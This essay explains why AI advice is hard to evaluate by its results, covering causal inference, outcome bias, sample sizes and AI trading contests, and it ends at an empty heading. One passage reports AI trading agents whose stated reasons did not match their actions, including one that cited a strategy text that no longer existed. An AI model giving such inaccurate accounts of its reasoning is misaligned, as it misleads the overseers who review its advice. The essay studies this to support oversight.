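# Checking AI advice when the outcome of the alternative is never observed

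## What is missing when we check advice by its result?

AI systems now give advice on matters where a mistake can harm someone's health or take away their liberty. A hospital may use one to recommend treatments, and a court may use one to recommend bail. An overseer, such as the treating doctor, the hospital's board, a regulator or a judge, has to decide whether the advice deserves trust. Following the advice and seeing what happens is the obvious check, and it is incomplete because the result depends partly on luck and nobody sees what the rejected option would have led to. Statisticians in causal inference have studied such unseen outcomes for about a century, and their vocabulary makes the problem much easier to state.

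Many of the examples come from medicine. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a 2026 study of physicians, describes AI systems that sort patients by the care they need, so that staff can recommend a treatment or order further tests. The systems make errors, and the study starts from the expectation that human supervisors will correct them, though supervisors can only correct the errors they recognise.

Suppose an AI system reads a patient's file and advises treatment. The doctor treats the patient, and the patient recovers. Among patients with similar files, 49% recover with the treatment and 21% recover without it. These percentages come from a hypothetical drug trial in Mueller and Pearl's *Personalized Decision Making* (2022), in which 490 of 1,000 treated men and 210 of 1,000 untreated men recover. Dawid and Senn reuse the figures in a reply, *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*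 (2023), and treat the two rates as known exactly, so sample size is not a concern.

The recovery alone shows very little about the advice. About one in five such patients gets better without treatment, and this patient may have been one of them.

This section distinguishes four things: the advice (the recommendation to treat), the decision (what the doctor does), the result (the recovery), and the result of the other option (what would have happened without treatment). The advice and the decision can differ, though people often conflate them. Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, received bail recommendations from a risk-scoring formula and departed from them in about a quarter of those cases, according to figures in Imai's *Evaluating AI and Machine Learning Algorithms for Causal Inference* (2026). When a judge departs from the recommendation, the recorded result is that of the judge's decision,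 and nobody observes what would have happened if the judge had followed the advice.

### The missing entry

A potential outcome is the result a case would have under a given option, whether or not anyone takes that option. Every patient has both a result with treatment, Y(1), and a result without it, Y(0), scored as 1 for recovery and 0 for no recovery. The table below gives six made-up patients whose files all resemble the first patient's, so the AI advises treatment for all six. The doctors follow this advice for patients 1 to 3 and decline it for patients 4 to 6.

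| Patient | Decision | Y(1), with treatment | Y(0), without treatment | Effect of treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | treat | 1 | ? | +1 or 0 |
| 2 | treat | 0 | ? | 0 or −1 |
| 3 | treat | 1 | ? | +1 or 0 |
| 4 | do not treat | ? | 0 | +1 or 0 |
| 5 | do not treat | ? | 1 | 0 or −1 |
| 6 | do not treat | ? | 0 | +1 or 0 |

Each question mark stands for a counterfactual outcome, the potential outcome of the option that the doctor did not take. *Problem of causal inference*, a textbook section by the statistician Stef van Buuren, describes a patient called Joyce who lives another four years after the standard treatment and would have died after one year with a new kind of surgery. Her doctors learn that she lived four years, but never learn how long she would have lived after the surgery. At least half of the outcomes needed to work out treatment effects are missing, and with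 three options it would be two thirds.

The last column of the table is the individual effect, the difference between the two potential outcomes of one case:

individual effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

A value of +1 means that treatment causes a recovery, 0 means that it makes no difference, and −1 means that it prevents a recovery. Patient 1, the patient from the story, recovered after treatment, so Y(1) is 1. This rules out −1, but the effect could still be +1 or 0. Dawid and Senn point out that the individual effect stays unobservable even after the result is in, because seeing one potential outcome prevents anyone from seeing the other.

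The two percentages help somewhat. Suppose there are 100 patients like this one, of whom 49 would recover if treated and 21 would recover if untreated. If all 21 are among the 49, the treatment causes 28 of the 49 recoveries, or 57%, and the rest would have happened anyway. At the other extreme, all 21 are among the 51 who fail to recover when treated, so the treatment causes all 49 recoveries and also 21 failures. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) has a formula for unconfounded data that gives the same bounds, 57% and 100%. So an overseer who knows the percentages can conclude that the treatment probably made the difference for this patient, but couldn't estimate that probability from the patient's recovery alone.

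The average effect is the mean of the individual effects over a group of cases. Writing E for the mean over the group:

average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

For patients like this one, the average effect of treatment is 0.49 − 0.21 = 0.28, or 28 extra recoveries for every 100 patients treated. Calculating each patient's effect and then averaging would require both results for each patient, which nobody has. But the average effect also equals the mean result with treatment minus the mean result without it, and different patients can supply those two means.

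Average results don't show how a treatment affected each person. Mueller and Pearl describe a trial in which 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it, so the average effect is zero. The drug might do nothing to anyone, or it might save a tenth of the patients and kill a different tenth. The trial results would be the same in both cases, and statisticians dispute whether a decision-maker should care which is true.

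### Holland's two ways around the problem

In *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), the statistician Paul Holland gave this difficulty its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes of the same case, so nobody can observe the effect on that case. For example, a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and then takes a test can't also have spent that year on the standard programme. Holland stressed the word "observe" because people do learn about effects in other ways.

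When someone flicks a light switch and the light comes on, everyone present is confident that it would have stayed off otherwise. Holland argues that even this confidence rests on assumptions about the room, which are so plausible that nobody notices them. If the light had been flickering on and off for no apparent reason a minute earlier, they would no longer be confident.

One way around the problem, which Holland called the scientific solution, is to assume that cases or moments are alike. If moments are alike, an option's result doesn't depend on when someone tries it, and trying one option doesn't change the result of the next. An experimenter can then try the options one after the other on the same object. Two objects can also stand in for each other if they would respond identically, and laboratory scientists prepare their samples with great care to make that assumption believable.

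A doctor could withhold a treatment for a month and then give it, but the later result may differ from what would have happened if the patient had been treated at the start. As the machine learning researcher Brady Neal explains in *The Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference*, the two match only if the effect of the earlier option has worn off and everything else relevant has stayed the same. If the patient has already recovered, the doctor can't make the comparison. Neal notes that computer programs are an exception, because anyone who controls a program can change one line, rerun it and see both results. Since an AI adviser is a program, an overseer with access to it can change an entry in the patient's file and see what the system would have advised. The overseer still can't see whether the patient would have recovered under the other option.

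The other way around the problem, which Holland called the statistical solution, replaces the individual effect with the average effect. It also needs an assumption. In the table, two of the three treated patients recovered and one of the three untreated patients did, a difference of one third. This difference equals the average effect for all six patients only if the two groups would have done equally well, on average, under the same option. It would be too small if the doctors had kept the treatment for the sickest patients, and too large if they had kept it for the strongest. Without any assumption, the six question marks can be filled in 64 ways, giving average effects from −1/3 to +2/3. Holland called the required assumption independence, meaning that the option a patient gets is unrelated to that patient's potential outcomes. Deciding by lot who gets treated makes this assumption plausible.

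Holland says that both solutions depend on assumptions nobody can test, because each assumption is a claim about the question marks. Checking that patient 4 is a fair stand-in for patient 1 would require comparing their results without treatment, and patient 1's is missing. Checking independence directly would require the untreated results of the treated patients, which are missing too. Careful work can make such an assumption more believable, but it can't confirm it by observation. In the case of the light switch, nearly everyone is right to believe the assumption anyway.

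Holland calls these assumptions "usually untestable", but one of them can sometimes be shown to be false. Someone who wants to apply an average effect to a single patient might assume that the treatment has the same effect on everybody. We can partly check this by splitting the group into subgroups and estimating the average effect in each. If the averages differ, the assumption is false, but it may also be false when they agree, because each subgroup can include both patients the treatment helps and patients it harms.

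By contrast, anyone can check a formal proof from its own text. Freer and Subramanian's *Lean* (2026) describes a proof checker of that name, in which a small trusted core checks proofs that nobody needs to trust in advance. The author's honesty and ability then matter much less, which is useful when the author is an AI. OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 45% of them came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The company has since retracted three, all without Lean code, because of a sign error. The error was in the text from the start, so finding it didn't require waiting for an event or knowing what a different proof would have achieved. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that it is the statement the author intended, and that AI-written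 proofs no one has reviewed call for stricter checks than usual. But these are questions about documents that the checker has, whereas the quality of advice to treat a patient depends partly on what would have happened otherwise, which no document records.

### Judging a rule and judging one piece of advice

"Was the AI's advice good?" can be a question about the system or about the patient. We never observe the outcome of the alternative, which limits what we can say about the patient far more than about the system.

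A hospital board deciding whether to keep the system is judging an advice rule, a fixed way of turning the facts of a case into a recommendation, which the technical literature calls a policy. Imai defines the value of a policy as the average result if everyone received the option it recommends. For patients like the one in the story, the value is 49% for the rule "treat", 21% for "do not treat", and 35% for tossing a coin. Dawid and Senn add that no other strategy based on the same information about these patients can beat 49%. These values are all averages, so the statistical solution is enough to estimate them if its assumption holds.

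A rule usually covers more than one kind of patient, so it can improve results overall while giving some patients bad advice. Suppose half of the hospital's patients resemble the one in the story, and the other half recover 30% of the time with treatment and 40% without it (these figures are invented). Overall, 39.5% recover if everyone is treated, 30.5% if no one is, and 44.5% if only the patients who resemble the one in the story are. A board that compared only "treat everyone" with "treat no one" would approve a rule that gives the wrong advice to half the patients. To discover this, it would have to estimate the average effect separately for each kind of patient, which it can do.

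The patient's family, or a court, is more likely to ask whether this piece of advice was good, which could mean two things. They might be asking whether it was the best recommendation given what the file showed. For the patient in the story it was, because 49% is more than 21%. The doctor could have known that before treating anyone, and it would still be true if the patient had died. Or they might be asking whether following the advice helped this patient. That is a question about the individual effect, and we can't answer it because the outcome of the alternative, marked with a question mark in the first row of the table, was never observed.

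Holland's school examples divide in the same way. A state education director choosing one reading programme for every first grader wants the average effect, which an experiment can provide. But Holland concedes that if effects vary a lot from child to child, the average may be irrelevant to any particular child, however carefully it is estimated.

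## How much does one good or bad result say about the advice?

One result is weak evidence about the quality of advice, and we can work out how weak. Suppose an overseer thinks an AI adviser is either good, in which case 60% of the patients who follow its advice recover, or poor, in which case 50% do. The overseer gives each possibility a 50% chance. Then one patient follows the advice and recovers.

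A recovery is 60/50 = 1.2 times as likely if the adviser is good. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule uses it to update the overseer's odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the advice is good ÷ chance of the result if it is poor)

The old odds were 1 to 1, so the new odds are 1.2 to 1, which is a probability of about 55%. If the patient had failed to recover, the ratio would have been 40/50 = 0.8 and the probability about 44%. With several patients whose results are independent, the overseer multiplies the ratios together:

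| Results | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the adviser is good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 recovery | 1.2 | 55% |
| 1 failure | 0.8 | 44% |
| 6 recoveries in 10 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 10 recoveries in 10 | 6.2 | 86% |
| 50 recoveries in 100 | 0.13 | 11% |
| 60 recoveries in 100 | 7.5 | 88% |

A good adviser should achieve six recoveries in ten cases, but that result raises the overseer's confidence in the adviser no more than a single recovery does, because the four failures offset most of the evidence from the six recoveries.

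A result is stronger evidence about the advice when good and poor advice would produce it at very different rates. Suppose good advice causes a fatal error once in 1,000 cases and poor advice once in 100 (invented figures). If the overseer starts out 50% confident that the advice is good, one fatal error lowers that to 9%, while one case without a fatal error raises it to only 50.2%. It would take about 254 cases without a fatal error to offset one fatal error. So it can be reasonable to investigate an adviser after one fatal error, even though one case without an error earns it almost no credit.

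### How many cases a comparison needs

The overseer in this example knows that patients recover 50% of the time with poor advice. In practice, an overseer usually has to estimate both success rates, for example from one group of patients whose doctors follow the AI and another group whose doctors don't. The standard formula for the number of cases in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

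Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and p(1 − p) measures how much luck affects the result of one case. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the true rates were equal, the test would give a false positive 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real difference of the assumed size 80% of the time.

For success rates of 60% and 50%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01 = 384. A slightly more exact version gives 388, so the overseer needs about 390 cases per group. For rates of 52% and 50%, the overseer needs about 9,800 cases per group, because a gap one fifth the size takes about 25 times as many cases. A hospital that sees ten such patients a week would need about a year and a half for the first comparison and nearly 38 years for the second.

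Small gaps are common because an AI's advice can only make a difference when the doctor would have chosen differently. Suppose the AI and the doctor agree in 80% of cases, and in the other 20%, patients recover 60% of the time with the AI's choice and 50% with the doctor's. Over all patients, the AI's advantage is 20% of 10 percentage points, or 2 points. If about half of all patients recover, detecting that gap by comparing everyone takes about 9,800 patients per group, or 19,600 in total. For most of these patients, the AI and the doctor agree, so the patient gets the same option whichever one the hospital follows, and the result adds only chance variation to the comparison.

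The hospital could instead get a recommendation from both the doctor and the AI for every patient, and toss a coin to choose which to follow only when they differ. It would need 780 disagreements, 390 in each group, which it would find among about 3,900 patients. The saving is larger when disagreements are rarer. If the AI and the doctor disagreed in only 5% of cases, comparing everyone would take about 314,000 patients, while randomising only the disagreements would take about 15,600.

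This only works if the doctor decides before seeing the AI's advice, since some doctors would otherwise go along with it and hide their disagreement. It also can't detect cases in the 80% where the doctor and the AI both recommend the wrong treatment, though comparing all the patients wouldn't reveal those either.

### When the overseer can't see the grounds

Sample sizes like these matter less if the overseer can judge the advice in some other way, which depends on who knows what. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) distinguishes three kinds of information. Actor information is what only the decision maker knew when deciding. Judge information is what only the person evaluating the decision knows, which usually includes the result. Joint information is what both know.

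A judge who knows everything the decision maker knew learns nothing about the quality of the decision from its result. In the earlier story, the doctor and the overseer both knew the two recovery rates, so they learned nothing new about the choice to treat when the patient recovered. People often let the result sway them anyway, as the next section describes. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing a red card from an ordinary deck, when you already know the proportion of red cards. If you don't know the proportion and start out thinking that every value is equally likely, drawing one red card raises your best estimate from 1/2 to 2/3. But what you learn can only help with later draws from the same deck, which is why they say that results can improve beliefs about probabilities only over a sequence of similar decisions.

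Results are also legitimate evidence when the AI may have known something the overseer did not. Suppose the AI advises against treating a patient whose file looks to the doctor like all the others, the doctor follows the advice, and the patient recovers. The overseer knows that only 21% of such patients recover untreated. This patient may have been lucky, or the AI may have noticed a pattern in the test results that identifies patients who recover untreated 80% of the time. If the overseer thought these two explanations equally likely beforehand, the likelihood ratio is 80/21, or about 3.8, and the probability that the AI noticed such a pattern rises from 50% to 79%. If the patient had not recovered, it would have fallen to 20%. Either result moves the overseer's estimate by about 30 percentage points, compared with about 5 in the first example.

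If the AI had pointed out the pattern and the overseer could have confirmed what it meant, the pattern would have been joint information, and the overseer would have learned nothing more from the recovery. But even a real pattern wouldn't prove that the advice was right, because patients with those test results might recover 90% of the time with treatment.

Baron and Hershey add that results are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. The reasons an AI system gives can be unreliable even without such a motive. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) recorded two fleets of AI trading agents over about six months. Some agents had instructions to state how far the price could move against them before the exchange closed their position. They stated this distance in 45% of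 the cases where they opened a position, and bet the same amounts whether they stated it or not. One agent took 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy text that no longer existed, and was still citing that text three weeks later.

The less an overseer can see and confirm of an AI's reasons for its advice, the more it has to rely on results, which are no less noisy when the reasons are hidden. An overseer who can't follow the reasoning behind a claimed 2-point improvement may need thousands of cases to find out whether the improvement exists.

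### What AI trading contests can show

Luck affects results even in trading, which looks like an ideal place to judge an AI by its performance. Profit is easy to measure, and feedback arrives quickly. The prices of assets the AI rejected are also public, so anyone can work out what another choice would have earned, as long as the AI's trades are too small to move the market. Not seeing the alternative's outcome is therefore much less of a problem than in medicine.

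In October 2025 the startup Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives without human help in a 17-day contest called Alpha Arena. All six received the same instructions and the same kind of market data, according to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances as $12,231 for Alibaba's Qwen3 Max and $10,489 for DeepSeek, with the other four models between $4,126 and $5,799. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) has the same figures for the top two but different ones for the rest, which put Grok 4 fourth and Gemini 2.5 Pro fifth, the reverse of ForkLog's order.

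Sina reports that Qwen made only 43 trades and Gemini made 238. If each trade were an independent success or failure, samples of this size could reliably detect only a difference in success rates of about 23 percentage points or more. But the trades weren't independent, since positions open on the same day rise and fall with the same market. In their own data, Barton and colleagues found that confidence intervals based on individual positions were about 2.5 times too narrow, and they now treat the day as the unit of evidence. An error of that size means the sample provides only about a sixth as much information as the same number of independent positions. If the same correction applied to Alpha Arena, Qwen's 43 trades would provide about as much information as seven independent trades.

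Success rates ignore how much each trade gained or lost, so investors often use the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return in excess of a safe investment's, divided by the volatility of the returns. *Testing Sharpe ratio* (2019) treats this ratio as an estimate with error and tabulates how high it must be to be statistically significant over a given period. As a rough guide, the annual ratio times the square root of the number of years should be at least 2. A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years to reach that. A trader with a 17-day record needs a ratio of about 9, well above the values of 0.5 to 2 that the paper works through.

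We can also compare the models with traders who have no skill. *Zero alpha* (2025) simulated random trading in the same cryptocurrencies, with similar leverage and a similar number of trades. Around 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money, and a random trader did as well as the leader in about 10% of simulations. But there were six contestants, and if six random traders competed independently, at least one would do that well in 47% of contests (1 − 0.9⁶). The true figure is probably lower because the contestants' bets overlap, but it is still a mistake to judge the leader as if someone had picked it in advance. The market turned soon afterwards, and by the end none of the six looked better than a random trader.

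In the next round, in late 2025, eight models each received $10,000 in each of four contests to trade assets tied to US technology stocks. Only 6 of the 32 results were profits, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Grok 4.20 had the best result, though its predecessor had lost roughly half its money in the first round. Sina puts Grok 4.20's return at 34.59% in its best contest and 12.11% across all four, so it must have averaged less than 5% in the other three. The version, the market and the instructions had all changed since the first round, so we can't tell whether Grok improved or got lucky.

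ThinkAdvisor also reports a comparison of 11 such contests by the blog Flat Circle. Each contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. Jim Moran, who writes the blog, thinks most of these contests are too short and too noisy for firm conclusions. Nof1 listed small samples and a short evaluation period among the flaws of its first round, and warned that early successes might be luck.

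A longer contest would help. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran 21 models for 50 days, but nobody can rerun those days to see how differently the same models might have finished. In *Foresight Arena* (2026), AI agents forecast events against the prices on a betting market. Its designers calculated beforehand that they would need at least 50 rounds to detect an edge of 0.02 on their scale, and they regard anything shorter as preliminary.

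Researchers can repeat a test on the same historical data to see how much of a ranking is luck. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) reports that the same model's Sharpe ratio can range from −1 to +2 across runs on identical market data. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested six models on three past periods of the US stock market, with 91 runs in total. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of the 2026 period were 8.7 points apart. If returns follow a bell curve, detecting a true gap of 8.7 points takes about five runs per model, and detecting a gap of 2 points takes more than 80. Even 80 runs would average out only the randomness in the model's choices, because they would all cover the same year.

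Wang also used the public prices to compare the agents' trades with random ones. For every purchase and sale, he substituted a random stock from the same sector on the same day, and he repeated this 1,000 times. On average, the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these alternatives, where no skill would give the 50th. None of the 91 runs earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles explained. This is weak evidence about any single run, because a year of trading is only long enough to detect an excess return of about 14% or more. The average excess return across all the runs is more informative, and it was slightly negative.

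Barton and colleagues similarly found no measurable difference in the quality of three leading models' decisions when they gave each model the same 416 recorded trading situations. In their live data, agents that did well in one period were no more likely to do well in the next. Moving an identical agent's schedule by 15 minutes turned a gain of $21 into a loss of $88.

Finding out how a model behaves takes far fewer runs than finding out whether its behaviour makes money. Nof1 observed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely bet on falling prices, while Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often did. Wang added one rule to an agent's instructions, telling it to keep 30% in cash when markets looked uncertain or risky. The share it held in stocks fell by 30.3 percentage points, and it fell in all six pairs of runs. Six pairs are enough to establish that the agent responds to such a rule, but far too few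 to establish that the rule makes money.

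## Do people judge decisions by their results even when they should not?

Baron and Hershey ran five experiments to see whether people ignore a decision's result when they already know everything the decision maker knew. They found that people mostly don't ignore it. This error is usually called outcome bias, and it means rating a decision by its result even when the result adds nothing to what one knows about the decision's quality.

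In the first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition that caused chest pain and had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

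Across all seven matched pairs of cases, the students rated the decision 0.70 points higher after a success. The design probably understates the bias, because every student rated both versions of each case. Many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, and in 46% of the pairs the two ratings were identical.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven showed the bias anyway. Four of the eight also said they had ignored the results, but each of those four had rated the successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

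The students may have suspected that the physician knew more than they had been told, which would have made the result legitimate evidence. The bias persisted when the patient made the decision, though it was smaller, at 0.48 points. In a later experiment with 29 students, Baron and Hershey tried to rule out the possibility that suspected extra knowledge explained the bias. The physician only advised the patient, other staff operated, and the students were told that the physician knew nothing they didn't. Baron and Hershey also excluded ratings from students who thought that results should count. A good result still raised the rating of the decision by 2.9 points on a 60-point scale, and the physician's predicted competence by 3.4 points on a 100-point scale. These effects are small, but this experiment most resembles judging an adviser.

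### Ratings also depend on the option not chosen

Medical cases can't show how people react to the result of the rejected option, because nobody knows it. Baron and Hershey therefore had 40 students rate choices between gambles, with a fair roulette wheel deciding the results. In one set of cases, a man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, and he learns how the gamble came out whichever he picks. The students rated his choice from −30 to +30:

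| His choice | How the gamble came out | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the gamble | he wins $300 | 7.5 |
| the gamble | he wins nothing | −6.5 |
| the certain $200 | he would have won $300 | 9.3 |
| the certain $200 | he would have won nothing | 15.1 |

Across all the gambles, a win raised the rating of the choice by 9.9 points. When the man passed up the riskier option, the students rated his choice 5.0 points higher if that option would have paid less than he received. So people who see the outcome of the alternative still show outcome bias, and they also react to luck in that second outcome.

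Baron and Hershey suspected that people who know the result of a decision pay more attention to the arguments that fit it. A death during surgery, for example, would make them think of the operation's risk. When students rated the importance of each argument, this pattern appeared for some kinds of decision but not for others. This shift in attention explains at most part of the bias. Some students also wrote that a good result showed the physician was lucky, as if luck were a lasting trait.

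### Larger samples and professional coaches

Twenty students are too few to measure the size of the bias well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, after publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. People rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.1 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the average ratings were 1.76 and 0.90, a gap of 0.77 standard deviations.

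*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey dataset of more than 2,000 people, includes a version of the same case. Respondents rated the decision 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a death. The operation that killed the patient seems to have had the lower stated mortality, 2% compared with 8%. If so, people rated the better decision lower.

Unlike the students of 1988, most people in Aiyer and colleagues' study thought that results should count. They rated the importance of the result at about 4.3 out of 5. They answered after rating the decision, so some may have been defending that rating. Others may have taken "evaluate the decision" to include how it turned out. Only 44 people said that the result should not count. They too rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96), though with so few people the size of the gap is uncertain.

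These participants had nothing at stake, but a professional coach can lose his job by misreading results. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, studied when coaches in the NBA, the top American basketball league, changed their strategy. A heavy defeat is a good reason to change because it suggests that the team is weak. But a team that loses by one point has played about as well as a team that wins by one point. Price reports in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* that narrow winners and narrow losers won nearly the same share of their previous five games and of their next five. A coach who used the score sensibly would therefore respond to both results in almost the same way. Coaches also know things that the data don't record, such as who played through an injury, but there is little reason to expect that knowledge to differ sharply between a one-point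 win and a one-point loss.

Price writes that in more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. BYU's *“Moral victories” might spare you from losing again*, a press release from the researchers' university, gives a larger difference, with coaches changing the line-up after a third of narrow losses and a quarter of narrow wins. Coaches also reacted to their opponents' free throws, which coaches can hardly influence. When opponents made 80% of these shots instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change his starters. The researchers estimate from their model that such overreactions lead to about one extra loss per team each season.

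An earlier working paper of the same name, also by Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), found a similar pattern among American football coaches, who revised their attacking strategy even when the defence was to blame for the loss. It also describes the bias as a distortion of Bayes' rule. The coach sees the margin of victory or defeat, which contains everything the score can reveal about his strategy. A biased coach then counts the win or loss as further evidence:

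new odds = old odds × (chance of this margin if the strategy is good ÷ chance if it is poor) × b after a win, or ÷ b after a loss

An unbiased coach has b = 1. Suppose a good strategy wins by 2 points on average and a poor one loses by 2, game margins have a standard deviation of 12 points, and the coach starts out 50% confident that his strategy is good (these figures are invented). A one-point win should raise his confidence to 50.7%, and a one-point loss should lower it to 49.3%. With b = 1.5, his confidence rises to 61% after the win or falls to 39% after the loss, even though a lucky shot in the last second can decide a one-point game.

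Meier, Flepp and Franck repeated the basketball study in *Replication* (2023) and found the same jump at the line between winning and losing. They also found outcome bias in women's professional basketball, college basketball and the National Football League, although it had weakened over time in some cases.

### Hindsight bias

Knowing a result can also make people overrate how predictable it was, which is called hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975. He gave people a scenario, told them how it ended, and asked what probability someone who didn't know the ending would have given it. Their answers were higher than those of people who hadn't been told. Lefgren and colleagues cite surveys that found the same effect in elections. Voters predicted the result on election day and recalled their predictions the day after, and the recalled predictions were closer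 to the true result than the original ones.

Suppose an AI advises sending a patient home when the file supports a 2% risk of a serious complication, and the patient then has that complication. Hindsight bias could lead an overseer to think that anyone could have seen a 20% risk. With outcome bias, the overseer would agree that the risk was 2% but still rate the advice lower because of the complication. Baron and Hershey stated the odds, which limited hindsight bias and let them isolate outcome bias. In a real review nobody states the odds, so both biases can lower the rating of the same advice.

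Hindsight bias and outcome bias call for different precautions. If the AI or the overseer writes down a probability beforehand, nobody has to reconstruct it from memory, which guards against hindsight bias. This does less about outcome bias, which appeared in the experiments even though participants were given the odds. Baron and Hershey say that knowing about outcome bias isn't enough to remove it, and they suggest reviewing a bad result from the decision maker's viewpoint at the time. Aiyer and colleagues cite some evidence for this from a 2016 study by Sezer and others, in which outcome bias shrank when people considered the decision makers' intentions before rating the decision.

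### Do people punish AI advisers more than human ones?

People often lose trust in an algorithm faster than in a person, which is usually called algorithm aversion. *Human aversion?* (2025) summarises a 2015 finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people penalise algorithms heavily for mistakes they would forgive in a human. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites later work in which people lost trust in algorithms more quickly after errors, however serious the errors were. This may be because people often expect algorithms to be nearly perfect. But *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) discusses algorithm aversion alongside evidence of algorithm appreciation, in which people trust computers too much.

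Knowing that advice came from an AI can lower people's opinion of it even before they see any result. In *Me vs. the machine?*, people read advice written by ChatGPT, and those who knew its source rated it as less effective and lower in quality than did those who thought a person had written it. But *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) found no significant difference in how useful 187 people rated ethical advice from GPT-4 and from a New York Times columnist.

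Losing trust in an AI after it makes an error is different from outcome bias. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, pharmacists worked with an AI that checked whether a pill was the right one. When it wrongly rejected a correct pill, their trust fell by about 16 points if the AI had advised them before they made their own judgement, and by about 18 if it had advised them afterwards. This was a factual error, which is evidence that the AI will make more. If an AI recommends an operation with an 8% mortality rate and the patient dies, the AI has made no such error. It may even be reasonable to react more strongly to an AI's factual errors than to a doctor's, because every hospital that uses the same system may get the same error.

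*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) tested whether an AI assistant could reduce the loss of trust when an expert adviser makes errors. The errors lowered people's trust in the adviser by about the same amount whether the assistant stepped in proactively, reactively or not at all.

The comparison closest to Baron and Hershey's is Stuart and Kneer's *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), which asked people how much they blamed humans, companies and AI systems for risky actions that did or did not cause harm. In general, people blamed AI systems as much as the others. But they blamed an AI less when it caused harm than when it caused none, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. Stuart and Kneer suspect that people want somebody to be responsible for a harm, and an AI doesn't fill that role. The study measured blame, not how people judge the quality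 of advice, so it doesn't settle whether outcome bias is stronger or weaker for AI advisers. Researchers could test this by repeating the bypass experiment with the same advice and stated odds, telling half the participants that the advice came from an AI and the rest that it came from a doctor.

### AI judges and AI learners

Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' output, and results can bias these grades too. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists known biases of language models used as judges, including a tendency to overlook faulty reasoning when the final answer is correct. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a repeat of a study on legal responsibility in which language models showed much larger hindsight bias than people did.

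Nakayashiki's own experiment tested whether AI agents learn the wrong lesson from bad luck. Each of 256 invented tasks offered two tools, and a log of past runs showed that one succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. A model read about a run in which an agent had used the better tool and it had failed by chance, then wrote a lesson for future runs. A new session of the same model received the log, the news of the failure and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

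On average across 11 models, the fresh session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when given the lesson and 0.4% of the time when given an irrelevant note instead, although it had the same log and the same information about the failure in both cases. Some of these choices may have been rational. In half of the tasks, nothing in the log indicated that failures were independent, so a failure might have meant that the tool was still broken. The lesson raised the rate by about 18 percentage points in those tasks, and by about 4 points in the tasks whose log ruled out that explanation. The lesson had little effect after lucky successes. When the worse tool had happened to succeed, models chose it 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note.

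Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39% of the time after reading its own lesson from a chance failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 called the failure "expected variance". When Nakayashiki added a note instructing the writer to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand, the average rate fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. A different instruction, which used the same wording after successes and failures and allowed the writer to say that nothing needed to change, cut it to 3.1%.

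### Training and selecting advisers on biased ratings

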